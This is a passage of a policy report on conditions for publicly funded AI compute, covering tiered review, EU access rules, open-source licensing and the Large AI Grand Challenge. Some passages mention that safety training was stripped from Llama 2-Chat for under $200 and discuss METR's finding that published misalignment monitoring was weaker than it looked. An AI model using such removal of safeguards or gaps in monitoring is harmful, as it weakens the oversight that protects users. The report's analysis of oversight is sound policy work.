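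Fine-tuning is harder to handle because it needs very little compute. It means training an existing model a little further, usually to specialise it or change its behaviour. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200. At about $2 an hour, $200 rents 100 GPU-hours, a hundredth of what UKRI gives first-time users after a light review. A company could also train a model on its own machines and use a small public allocation only for the last stage. In both cases, the funder can tell almost nothing from the allocation about how capable the resulting model will be.

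EU rules offer limited help here. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, someone who makes only minor changes to a model does not take on the duties of its provider. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, described a draft that set the threshold for systemic-risk duties at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, more than one and a half times the largest allocation in UKRI's call. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a strong one, and the Commission does not require them to count the compute that went into the strong model.

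A funder could instead count all the compute used to build the starting model. This would correctly put the company's last-stage project in the top tier, but it would also put every student who adapts a large open-weight model there. Reviewers would be overwhelmed by harmless projects, and the few people with bad intentions could rent 100 GPU-hours elsewhere. It seems better to ask each small applicant which model they are starting from, what they want to change and whether the change could weaken the model's safeguards. Most could answer in a few lines, and only worrying answers would need a full review.

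### Checking the safety claims

Even if a test is well chosen, the funder still has to judge the result. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims that nobody intended. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that the methods behind the report would have detected a higher risk.

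METR also saw examples omitted from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A funder that relied on published documents would have overestimated the monitoring. A safety condition therefore needs a clause that gives evaluators access to confidential material, and the funder needs evaluators who can interpret it.

Such people are scarce. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, for a market that includes every leading developer in the world. The European Commission has acknowledged that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may at first be inconsistent. Toh and Jain compare three options for who assigns models to tiers. Developers can do it quickly but without independent verification, while regulators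 have authority but tend to be slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent evaluation body such as a national AI safety institute. For public compute, the funder could assign most projects to tiers itself and leave only the largest to such a body.

METR's finding is less discouraging for public compute than it first appears, because most recipients would be making the claim that held up best, that their models could not do the harm. A model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP is far behind the frontier. Testing whether it can plan a cyberattack is difficult but possible, whereas nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a highly capable model would choose to. So a safety condition is easiest to check for mid-sized projects and hardest for the projects that worry its proponents most. Evaluators can still underestimate a model if they don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities,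 or if someone later improves it with further training.

### Restricting the purpose instead

A funder could avoid many of these measurements by deciding what people may use the compute for. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, does this on its own cluster. According to CAIS, users may work only on machine-learning safety research projects that its staff have approved in advance. It excludes work that improves general capabilities, even if that work would also improve safety as a by-product. This condition is far narrower than the EU's rule that applicants' AI be "trustworthy and ethical".

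Once CAIS has approved a project, it puts no limit on the number of GPUs or GPU-hours. Research leaders report on their progress at up to three review points a year, in February, June and October, and lose access if they fail to do so. A single job needs special permission to run for more than 48 hours, which makes it hard to start a long training run unnoticed. CAIS can temporarily or permanently suspend anyone who uses the cluster for something other than their approved project, but it has to know what the jobs are doing to detect such use.

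Restricting the purpose of projects takes little work because staff can judge most proposals by reading them. It needs no FLOP threshold, which would go out of date, and it applies equally to fine-tuning projects and large training runs. But reviewers would find it hard to separate safety research from capabilities research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Safety research can also be dangerous, since some of it involves building models that deceive or attack so that researchers can study them. Such a project would easily pass a purpose test but still need the tests and security measures of a high tier.

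CAIS has a cluster for safety research, so it can turn away everyone else. A government that buys a supercomputer for climate scientists, hospitals and start-ups has to serve them too. It could reserve a share of the hours for safety research under rules like those of CAIS, and use tiers for the rest.

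## What does the EU's "trustworthy and ethical" rule require of applicants?

EU law restricts what the EU's public compute can be used for, though far more loosely than CAIS does. Article 16(2a) of the regulation that governs EuroHPC JU admits "only proposals for developing trustworthy and ethical AI models, systems and applications" to the EU's AI supercomputers, and the proposals must also fit the EU's values. *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024), published in the Official Journal on 19 June 2024, inserted this article. It is the clearest legal example of a values-based condition on public compute and applies directly in every member state, but it is much less clear what an applicant must do to satisfy it.

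### From announcement to law

On 13 September 2023 the European Commission announced that it would open the EU's supercomputers to start-ups in "trustworthy AI". In November it promised access to "ethical and responsible" start-ups. Digital Watch's *European Commission opens access to supercomputers to accelerate AI development* adds that the Commission would pick up to four promising start-ups to use EuroHPC machines. According to European Sources Online, the Commission proposed the legal change on 24 January 2024. The Council adopted it on 17 June.

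In November 2023, "trustworthy and ethical" described the company, but in the final law it describes the company's proposal. A company can therefore qualify or fail because of its project, regardless of its record.

The European Parliament tried to add an ethics test to the access criteria. It approved the plan in April 2024 by 525 votes to 32, with amendments summarised in its *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Parliament wanted the criteria to follow "Ethics by Design", in which developers deal with ethical requirements from the start of a project instead of checking for problems at the end. The summary on Parltrack, a site that follows Parliament's files, also mentions the Horizon Europe Ethics Appraisal Mechanism, under which applicants for EU research grants assess their own projects and independent experts examine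 those that raise serious issues. The Council had to consult Parliament on this law but was free to ignore its amendments, and the final text includes neither idea.

The Council defined "AI factory" and "AI-optimised supercomputer" but not "trustworthy" or "ethical". Officials could borrow a meaning from a Commission expert group, which described trustworthy AI in 2019 as lawful, ethical and robust, or from the EU treaties, which list values such as human dignity, equality and the rule of law. But the regulation refers to neither, and these terms are too general to settle hard cases. For example, if a start-up wants to train a model to rank job applicants, whether the model is consistent with equality depends on the training data, the pattern of errors and how employers use the rankings. Article 16(2a) does not require anyone to examine these.

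The regulation gives EuroHPC JU's Governing Board, which represents the Commission and the participating countries, the job of setting special access conditions for the AI machines. The board amended its general access policy in July 2024, within days of the regulation entering into force. Any usable test of "trustworthy and ethical" would therefore have to come from the board's policy or from the individual calls for applications.

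The rule probably also covers only the Union's share of each machine's computing time, because the article ties the access conditions to that share. The Union's share cannot exceed half the total, and participating countries control the rest. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), a slide presentation, sets aside up to 30% of EuroHPC's share for industrial innovation, or at most about 15% of a machine's total time.

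### The hiring start-up applies

Since April 2025 companies have had three ways into the AI Factories:

| Access mode | Compute | Duration | How EuroHPC JU selects projects | Advertised speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small allocation | 1 to 3 months | Eligibility and technical checks, first come, first served | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | First come, first served | 4 working days |
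| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | Expert panel, after one of two cut-off dates a month | About 10 days |

Suppose the hiring start-up begins with Playground, submitting a brief application that explains why its project suits the call. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes a two-part assessment of eligibility and technical feasibility, with no competition between applicants. Article 16(2a) is a rule about eligibility, so it would most naturally be applied in the eligibility check. According to Stoehr's *AIF User Journey*, a presentation for prospective users, EuroHPC JU does that check itself. The Playground page mentions no ethical criterion for it.

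To use Fast Lane, the start-up needs some experience with supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers expert support and a decision within four working days, again without a competition. Yet a company could receive 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters, without any outside expert having read its proposal.

Large Scale is the only one of the three modes with a panel. A June presentation, Pelegrin (2026), identifies it as the AIF Industrial Innovation Group. Its members could ask the start-up how it will test for discrimination, and they are best placed to apply Article 16(2a) in earnest. But winners of challenges run by the EIC Accelerator, the EU's main grant scheme for individual start-ups, pass without further evaluation and get priority. The EIC is part of Horizon Europe, and its grants go through the ethics appraisal that Parliament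 had in mind, so these companies may well have had a closer ethical review than any other applicants.

### The scoring criteria

Other EuroHPC calls for AI projects show how expert review works in more detail. In the AI call that EuroHPC JU (2024) ran before the new rule, officials first checked the paperwork. The supercomputing centre then judged whether the project was technically feasible, and two independent experts gave it up to five points for each of three things:

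- **Excellence:** the quality and merit of the project.
- **Innovation and impact:** how new the project is and what it could contribute.
- **Implementation:** whether the work plan is good and feasible.

A proposal needed at least three points on each criterion and ten in total. Those that passed received computing time in the order they arrived, until it ran out. An expert who thought a hiring model was harmful could give it a lower score for impact, but a proposal could also get full marks without discussing ethics.

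The criteria stayed the same after the law changed. EuroHPC JU (2025) advertised a January 2025 version of this call as support for "ethical artificial intelligence" and again listed excellence, innovation and impact, and implementation as the criteria. The current call for researchers, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), lists the same criteria, with a stated "focus on ethical" AI. EuroHPC says in both calls that it wants to support ethical AI, but it does not score ethics separately. In Britain, UKRI scores applicants' ethics plans, although no comparable law governs eligibility.

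The call pages refer applicants to the access policy and, in some cases, to separate terms of reference for the full rules. Those documents or the application form could include a declaration or an ethics question without contradicting anything above. A declaration would matter because a false one would give an operator a clear reason to end a project. But it would still be the applicant's own judgment of its work, and would test that work only if someone else checked it.

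### Can anyone review ethics in two days?

EuroHPC emphasises speed when it presents the scheme to companies. In November 2025, it told start-ups that it had made applications faster and simpler to suit industry, and that projects could start within days (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

Two days is enough time for a reviewer to reject a project with an openly unacceptable purpose, such as a system that manipulates vulnerable people. Finding out whether a hiring model discriminates takes longer, and before training, the reviewer can assess only the plan because no model exists yet.

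EuroHPC could therefore keep its fast modes and still ask every applicant what the model is for and who might be harmed, sending only the worrying answers to a specialist. It could also check projects in the first two modes again at renewal, since their allocations last no more than three months. EuroHPC already gives larger projects more scrutiny, much as Heim and Anderljung proposed in their scheme for tiered access. Unlike that scheme, EuroHPC's published criteria don't address how people might misuse the result. Small projects can also create this risk, since fine-tuning away a model's safeguards takes very little compute.

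### What users promise

EuroHPC JU's public FAQ on the AI Factories lists three general commitments, none of which concerns the ethics of the model. Users agree to acknowledge the computing time in their publications, contribute to events that publicise results, and submit a report when they finish.

This omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because Article 16(2a) governs who gets access, while the FAQ describes what users owe once they have it and refers them to each call's documents for more. But if the hiring start-up describes a careful plan in its application and then drops it halfway through the project, it has broken none of the three commitments. EuroHPC would have to argue that the project was no longer the one it had approved.

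Applicants to EuroHPC's 2024 AI call made a more specific promise not to use their results for military purposes. Some research has both civilian and military uses, but a company can understand what this promise forbids and an official can recognise an obvious breach, neither of which is true of a promise to be ethical. However, the only penalty in the call's list of obligations was for failing to file the final report.

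### Evidence of enforcement

The call pages, access presentations and FAQ report no refusals, suspensions or audits under Article 16(2a). They also do not give the number of applications EuroHPC has approved under the three industrial modes. Without counts of approvals and refusals, readers cannot calculate how often the rule changes a decision.

A lack of reported refusals would not show whether the rule works or is simply not enforced. Even if the rule works, companies with objectionable plans may not apply, and an official who rejects a Playground application has no reason to announce it. A count of refusals by reason, with ethics separate from missing paperwork and unsuitable software, would be more informative.

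EuroHPC publishes a great deal about its other decisions. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* listed 551 items in November 2026, including Governing Board decisions that approve the projects chosen for its large scientific allocations. EuroHPC added its consolidated activity report for 2025 on 23 November. A report like this could easily include a table of refusals without naming any company.

### Gigafactories

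The largest AI Factories will have around 25,000 advanced AI processors each. AI gigafactories, the next step, are to have more than 100,000, according to Pelegrin. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which took effect in January, is the legal basis for the gigafactories. In the regulation's preamble, the Council expects AI Factories to develop "mainly middle-range AI models" and gigafactories to handle the next generation of frontier models.

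The new article on gigafactories, 12b, does not require users' AI to be trustworthy or ethical. The word "trustworthiness" appears once, as part of the quality of service that an operator must offer. In the 2024 preamble, the Council wrote of supporting responsible research and innovation "in trustworthy and ethical AI", but the corresponding sentence in 2026 mentions only "responsible innovation in AI".

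The article's rules for users concern location, price and priority. The Governing Board must grant the Union's computing time to users in eligible countries, make it free for public bodies and for the innovation work of smaller companies, and reserve some for EU-funded research. It may write separate rules for strategic projects and for projects related to security. The article also permits free computing time for projects, chosen through an EU-wide competition, that develop open frontier models, on condition that the models become widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. This commons condition is considerably more definite than Article 16(2a).

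Public bodies will control only part of each site. The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match its payment. Each funder gets computing time in proportion to what it pays, so if the EU and the participating countries each pay 17%, together they get about a third of the time and the private consortium gets the rest.

It is unclear whether Article 16(2a) covers the public third. The Council left the article in place in 2026, and it still applies to "AI-optimised supercomputers". A gigafactory, by definition, contains "AI-optimised computing capacity", a similar but different term. If the EU helps to pay for the equipment, EuroHPC JU owns a share of it, and a lawyer could argue that this share is an AI-optimised supercomputer. The argument is weaker if the EU buys computing time in advance, because EuroHPC JU then owns none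 of the equipment. EuroHPC JU tells bidders they may choose either funding model.

The 2026 call for gigafactories mostly concerns the companies that will run them. The *Tender Specifications* (2026) have a chapter on who may bid, and EuroHPC JU briefed bidders on eligibility, European sovereignty and award criteria. Detailed terms for users belong in the Governing Board's access conditions and in its agreements with operators, so the board could still add an ethics test there.

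The Council was much more exact about foreign influence. Each gigafactory must have a public governance body, which has to approve in advance any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might endanger the EU's interests, autonomy or security. The operator must also send the Governing Board an audit report every January, with data on how users spent the Union's computing time. Article 16(2a) states its requirement without saying who applies it, what triggers a review or whether a decision is needed before access begins.

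### A filter or a statement of values?

The rule's wording, timing and scope support the view that it is a real filter. Ineligible proposals get no access, whatever their scientific merit, and EuroHPC can reject a project without showing that it is illegal. The Council wanted the rule to apply alongside the AI Act, and the rule came into force on 9 July 2024, about three weeks before the Act did and well before the Act's main duties began. The rule also covers projects that the Act does not, such as models that a developer uses only for research.

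However, giving early effect to the AI Act would mean checking applicants against some of its contents, such as its prohibited uses or documentation duties, and Article 16(2a) does not refer to any of these. A company could comply with the whole Act and still be refused, or be admitted without anyone checking whether it complies.

The other reading, that the rule is a statement of values with no test behind it, fits the published procedure better. Parliament proposed a test, but the Council did not adopt it. EuroHPC's scored criteria were the same before and after the rule, and two of the three industrial modes have no expert panel. The Council may have preferred to leave the details to the Governing Board, which would be sensible for a law about fast-changing technology. But applicants cannot yet tell from the board's calls what would get an application refused under the rule.

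The rule therefore seems to require little of an ordinary applicant like the hiring start-up, beyond a project that nobody at EuroHPC finds objectionable. Its main value is as a reserve power that would let EuroHPC refuse computing time for a lawful but repugnant project without inventing a reason. Such a refusal would be easier to defend if EuroHPC had published its criteria first, because a rejected applicant could fairly ask which standard it had failed to meet.

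## What counts as a contribution to a digital commons?

A condition that only required recipients to contribute to the digital commons would leave applicants unsure what to provide, much as Article 16(2a) does. A research group that publishes a paper has contributed something, and so has a company that releases a language model with its code and training data. A funder has to choose which kind of contribution it wants and specify it in the terms.

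| Contribution | What others can do with it | What it costs the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Learn the method and results | Writing time, and a hint to rivals about what works |
| Benchmark or tool | Test or build their own models | Documentation and upkeep |
| Code | Inspect the method and reuse it on their own data | Tidying up, and some of its head start |
| Model weights | Run and fine-tune the model without paying to train it | The power to charge for access, permanently |
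| Training data | Check what the model learned from, and train other models | Legal clearance, storage and the risk of lawsuits |
| Full training recipe | Rebuild an equivalent model and test claims about it | Careful records throughout, and most remaining trade secrets |
| Lasting support | Use the model without owning chips, and get fixes | Staff and machines for as long as the promise runs |

Requests further down the table are generally more burdensome, but the burden depends on the recipient. Publishing weights is much easier for a university lab than for a start-up. Publishing training data is difficult for both, because a developer may be legally allowed to train on a text that it could not legally republish.

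A bigger contribution doesn't always reach more people. The 15-billion-parameter model from the tiering example fits on a single good GPU, so thousands of small organisations could run it from the weights. The full recipe would let someone rebuild the model, but the same 2 million GPU-hours would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. Few could afford that, although many researchers would learn from reading it.

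Even a small contribution may need upkeep. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a benchmark that nobody maintains. Once developers have trained their models on its questions, a high score no longer means much.

### What the licence allows

Suppose a company wants to build a product on a model that a publicly funded project has put online. Whether it may do so depends on the licence. Four kinds are common:

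| Licence | What it permits | Can the release count as open-source AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Any use, including in closed products, usually with credit to the author | Yes |
| Share-alike | Any use, but anyone who passes on a modified version must keep the same terms | Yes |
| Non-commercial | Research and personal use, but no commercial use | No |
| Responsible-use | Any use except those on a list of prohibited purposes | No |

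The last column applies the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. A ban on commercial use doesn't meet this definition because it limits the purpose, and neither does a ban on dangerous use, even a sensible one. The OSI expressly allows share-alike terms.

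Besides using a free licence, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The OSI's FAQ on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists the models that volunteers used to test the definition. Pythia, OLMo and Google's T5 were among those that passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Mistral had released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, so it must have failed because of missing components.

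The Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires developers of open-source AI to share whatever training data they legally can and say where to find or buy the rest. If they cannot share some data at all, such as patient records, they must describe it well enough for a hospital to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients. Critics say that without the full data nobody can properly reproduce or audit a model. The OSI replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude most medical models. The OSI's position seems more practical for public compute, because hospitals are among the users a government wants.

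Share-alike terms would require a large company that improved the model and distributed the result to share its improvements, which can appeal to a funder worried about value capture. But an ordinary share-alike licence would not apply if the company offered the improved model only as an online service, because it would not have distributed the model. The OSI also points out that nobody yet knows whether copyright covers model parameters. If it doesn't, a licence that relies on copyright may not bind someone who got them from a third party.

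Vague terms also encourage openwashing, the practice of presenting a system as open while withholding the parts others need to check or rebuild it. Garrido-Merchán draws here on Widder and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that many nominally open systems are closed in substance. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, supports this view. Developers scored worst on their data, the labour behind it and their compute, even when they scored well on access to the finished model.

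Some "open" releases have licences that the developer can revoke. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the licence for Meta's Llama is restrictive and explicitly revocable. A funder that asked only for "an open model" might have to accept a release like that. It could avoid the problem by naming the OSI's definition in the agreement, or by listing the files it expects and requiring irrevocable terms.

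### Publish or pay

The US Department of Energy has attached a sharing condition to its supercomputers since at least 2008. Users get free machine time if they intend to publish their results and pay the full cost if they want to keep them private. INCITE stated the rule in a 2008 FAQ, and in October of that year the Department of Energy (2008) announced standard agreements for both kinds of user. The DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same rule for its other research facilities.

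Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs the Frontier supercomputer, offers companies a free track and a paid one. On the free track, a company agrees to release "meaningful research results" and to use its best efforts to publish them in a journal or conference proceedings. A company whose output is strictly proprietary pays a cost recovery fee instead. Most projects at Oak Ridge's computing facility are on the free track.

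According to Argonne National Laboratory's *User Facility Agreements*, users may keep title to their inventions whether or not they pay for time at the facility. In return for free time, the government gets a royalty-free licence and some oversight of how the user exploits the invention. If the user pays, the government's rights are "extremely limited".

Paying does not improve the chance of access, because INCITE puts both kinds of proposal through the same peer review. Paying users do not get complete secrecy either. NERSC's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), a template from the department's computing centre in Berkeley, requires the two sides to agree on a list of results for public release. It also gives the government unlimited rights in any technical data that the user leaves on the system when the agreement ends, which might include a company's model weights if it forgot to remove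 them.

The fees for paying users are hard to find. NERSC's template leaves the amount blank, and the centre sets new rates each fiscal year. The best public clue is in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, where Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026) tell applicants that an average award is worth "several million dollars". The average project on Frontier in 2026 received 827,000 node-hours. If "several" means five, a node-hour is worth about $6, or $1.50 for each of the node's four GPUs. This is a guess at the value of the time, and the actual fee could differ. According to PolicyRisk (2026), a pricing rule that the department proposed in 2026 would keep access free for publishable research and keep charging full cost for the rest.

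The publishing duty requires very little of AI companies. INCITE doesn't treat the use of secret software or input data as proprietary, so a company can withhold its code and training data and publish only its findings. This works well for an engine maker that simulates airflow over a turbine blade, because other engineers can use the findings. But when the computation produces a model, a company can report how well the model performs without letting anyone else run it. Oak Ridge does not specify whether a company that withholds its weights has released its meaningful results. Argonne's terms would exclude some of these companies from the free track anyway, because they bar work directed towards a specific commercial product.

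The rule's structure is more useful than its definition of sharing. It charges companies for secrecy and lets each one decide whether to pay, so officials do not have to guess how much openness a particular start-up can survive.

### BLOOM

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, is a much larger contribution. BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained it on France's public supercomputer Jean Zay. Researchers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, helped to lead the collaboration. BigScience's *Short history* dates the application for 5 million hours of computing time to February 2021. Training began in March 2022 on 384 A100 chips, according to BigScience.

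Published figures for the training compute differ. GENCI, the French agency for national supercomputing, gives 1,082,990 hours over three and a half months, while CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* gives 5 million. GENCI's figure fits the hardware, since 384 chips running for that long would use just under a million GPU-hours. CNRS, the national research organisation, may have quoted the size of the grant. At the speed GENCI reports, the training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of what the largest allocation in UKRI's 2026 call could supply.

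Besides the finished weights, BigScience published its training logs while the run was still going, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model from partway through training), and a detailed model card, which describes a model's intended uses and limits. Sharing checkpoints requires little from the developer beyond storage, and it lets other researchers study how a model's abilities develop without training one themselves. A funder could reasonably ask any large project that releases its weights to release checkpoints too.

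BigScience also restricted the use of BLOOM through a Responsible AI License, which GENCI describes as limiting potentially dangerous uses. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues call the model "open-access" rather than "open-source" in the title of their paper, *BLOOM*. The Open Source Initiative does not count BLOOM as open source either, but only because of the licence. It judged that BLOOM would probably qualify if BigScience changed the terms, so the code and the information about the data must have been more or less sufficient.

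BLOOM shows that a project can release almost everything it makes using a computing allocation of a size governments now routinely offer. But BigScience, which built BLOOM, set out to make an open model, so its example is weak evidence of what a company would share if openness were only a condition of getting chips.

### Are released weights enough?

Garrido-Merchán argues that even a generous release does not create a commons, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local communities had managed for generations. These communities decided who could take what, who had to contribute, and what happened to people who broke the rules. Ostrom distinguished such a commons from open access, where anyone may take from the resource and nobody has to maintain it.

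By that standard, published weights are only open access. Copying a model does not use it up, but somebody still has to host the files, keep the documentation accurate and defend the licence, and publishing the weights does not determine who will. It also gives no one else a say over the data and compute behind the model, so a company can publish its weights and remain the only organisation able to build the next version. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a model belongs to a commons only if a community also has collective control over the resources that produced it.

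Public compute programmes also have difficulty meeting this standard. Garrido-Merchán calls the US National AI Research Resource a "quasi-commons" because administrators, not users, decide who gets access. If people train a model on shared machines and then close it, the programme has "redistributed effort without redistributing power".

This test and the OSI's produce opposite results for some models. BLOOM is Garrido-Merchán's leading example of collective model-building, but its licence doesn't meet the OSI's definition. T5 meets the OSI's definition, but Google built it and no outside community governs it. Garrido-Merchán and the OSI disagree about whether a community may restrict what individuals do. Garrido-Merchán thinks it may, and cites Indigenous peoples who control how others use data about them. The OSI protects each user's freedom, even against a community's well-meant rules.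 A funder that required models to be both "open-source" and "commons-governed" would have excluded BLOOM and T5.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* classifies institutions and does not measure whether people do better with community-governed models than with ordinary releases. Its standard is also hard to turn into a funding condition, because a funder can require good documentation but cannot make a community form.

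Tan and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that model weights alone are "inert", in a paper first circulated in July 2025 as *If open source is to win, it must go public*. Before most people can use a model, someone has to run it on expensive chips, fine-tune it, connect it to tools and build an interface. The conversations that would help improve the model also stay scattered among the companies that host it.

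A small charity could download the BLOOM model for free and still be unable to use it. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 352 gigabytes, so loading them requires five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting a server with eight such chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140,000 a year, excluding staff.

Tan and colleagues therefore want public money to pay for running and improving open models as well as training them, and want publicly accountable institutions to host them. A few such services exist. The nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility uses donated compute to give the public free access to models such as Switzerland's Apertus, and the National Deep Inference Fabric lets American researchers examine the inner workings of models they could not host themselves. Lab Manager's *Argonne National Laboratory Launches Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*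 describes a similar service for scientists, which runs on the laboratory's own machines.

Someone who regards any usable release as a public return would find all this excessive, because commercial hosts already run open models cheaply and smaller models work on an ordinary computer. Tan and colleagues reply that a company can change its terms or withdraw its service, citing Alibaba's decision to end free access to its coding tool Qwen Code in April 2026. But people who have downloaded a model keep their copies when a free service closes. The example supports publicly run services, but it doesn't show that a plain release is worthless.

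Their download figures are also mixed. In January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million monthly downloads and the nonprofit model OLMo 3-7B had only 170,000, which suggests that well-funded companies dominate. But an audio model from LAION, a nonprofit that trained its models on public supercomputers and had public help with storage, had 14 million. People evidently found it useful without a national service to run it for them.

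For a single grant of computing time, the case for accepting a usable release seems stronger. The two papers show that releases will not break up the concentration of power in AI, but one project was never likely to do that. Their point about maintenance does matter for the grant's terms, because start-ups close and research groups disband, so neither can reliably promise lasting support. The funder should ask for a documented release under irrevocable terms, store a copy itself, and pay for hosting if enough people want the model.

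### Giving back something else

Some companies cannot publish their main product and stay in business. A funder that still wants them to use its computing can ask for something else in return. For example, it could ask this of a start-up that receives a million GPU-hours, worth about $2 million at $2 an hour.

A company could agree to delay release, selling access to the model for a year or two before publishing the weights. But models age quickly, and after two years the public might receive one that hardly anyone wants. The company could also go bankrupt or change its mind during the wait. A short delay, with a third party holding the weights from the day training ends, would address most of these problems.

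With a revenue share, the start-up might pay 3% of its sales until it had returned $4 million. It would owe nothing if the product failed, which suits a risky business. But the two sides would have to agree which sales came from the model, which gets difficult once the company has built several more models on top of it. Tan and colleagues mention lighthouses as a precedent. Everyone at sea can use them, and some countries funded them through dues on shipowners.

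With equity, the government doesn't have to trace sales because it owns part of the whole company. If the start-up was worth $20 million including the compute, a $2 million allocation would buy 10%. The public would share in a large success, but most stakes would probably end up worthless, and officials would have to value young companies.

Finally, the start-up could give computing time back to other researchers. An hour on an old chip is worth much less than an hour on a new one, so the agreement should measure the amount owed in FLOP and set a deadline. Many start-ups own no chips and would have to rent them to meet this obligation, which makes it little different from paying cash. This arrangement would suit a cloud company with idle machines much better.

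Of these four, only delayed release adds to the commons directly. The others give the government money or computing time, which it would have to spend on open projects to get a comparable result. A programme could still offer companies a choice, as the Department of Energy does. Computing time might be free for those that release their models at once, half price for those that release them after a year, and full price for those that never do.

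## What happened when governments gave compute in exchange for open models?

Since BLOOM, the EU, South Korea and India have given large amounts of compute to companies and hoped for open models in return. The EU's first attempt is the most useful test, because all five recipients were businesses and their deadline has passed. Only one recipient appears to have published a model of the size the EU asked for.

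### The Large AI Grand Challenge

The European Commission and EuroHPC JU opened the Large AI Grand Challenge in November 2023. According to the Commission's *The Large AI Grand Challenge is ongoing*, only small and medium-sized companies established in the EU could enter, and each had to apply alone with a purely civil project. A winner would get €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours on one of two supercomputers, LUMI in Finland or Leonardo in Italy. It would have 12 months to use those hours and train a language model with at least 30 billion parameters from scratch.

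Each winner should have had enough compute to train a model of the minimum size, even with failed runs and experiments. A common rule for using training compute efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter, or 600 billion tokens for a model of that size. Training it would take about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 240,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips at 40% utilisation. That is an eighth of what each winner received.

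A panel judged 94 proposals on whether the team had trained large models before, had a good reason to use a supercomputer, and planned a model that differed substantially from existing ones. The four winners, announced in June 2024, were Lingua Custodia (France), Unbabel (Portugal), Tilde (Latvia) and Textgain (Belgium). They shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours. EuroHPC JU then gave another 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5, in Barcelona, to the fifth-ranked applicant, Multiverse Computing (Spain).

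Official accounts differ on what the winners had to do in return. *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research news service, says all five teams "will have to" either share their models under an open-source licence that excludes commercial use or publish what they learned. LUMI's own announcement said the winners "are expected to" do so, and The Next Web's *EU awards €1M and 8 million supercomputing hours to 4 AI startups* (2024) also used "expected". The Commission's summary of the call, which applicants would have read first, did not mention any release.

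Even the stricter wording was weak, because a company could keep its model private and publish a paper instead. The term also allowed an "open-source" licence to bar commercial use, which the usual definition of open source doesn't permit. A winner could therefore have met the condition with a model that other businesses weren't allowed to use.

### What the winners released

Tilde, a translation company, did more than the competition required. In September 2025 it released TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 languages. According to LUMI, the prize's 2 million hours of computing time made this possible. The model's permissive CC-BY-4.0 licence lets businesses use it too. Tilde also published a paper, so it met both versions of the release term.

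Tilde trained the model on about 2 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times the compute of the minimum model above. Tilde wanted the model to serve Nordic and eastern European languages that other developers neglect, and its own tests suggest that it succeeded. On an Icelandic reading test, TildeOpen scored 86%, against 54% for a preview of EuroLLM-22B, another European model. On school science questions, it scored slightly higher than its European rivals in eastern European languages and slightly lower in western European ones.

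TildeOpen is less useful to the public than those scores imply. It is a base model, which continues text but has no training in following instructions, and Tilde warns that it has no safety features yet. Its page recorded about 2,100 downloads in a month, compared with 170,000 for OLMo 3-7B, the nonprofit model that Tan and colleagues used to illustrate how far open projects trail Meta. TildeOpen's size and narrow audience may explain part of the gap, but few people seem to be using it directly. Tilde itself was using the model in its own product by February 2026, so publishing the base model evidently did not stop it from selling a specialised version.

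Lingua Custodia, which sold language software to the finance industry, renamed itself Dragon LLM and scaled down its plan. In October 2025 Dragon LLM (2025) launched Dragon, a new design for language models, and thanked the competition for access to Leonardo and JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine. Anyone can download the first model, but it has only 3.6 billion parameters, about an eighth of the minimum. The company reports in *Dragon 3B Base alpha* that the model roughly matches two models of similar size trained on three to five times as much data. Its small lead over one of them, Qwen3-4B, comes entirely from one of the seven tests.

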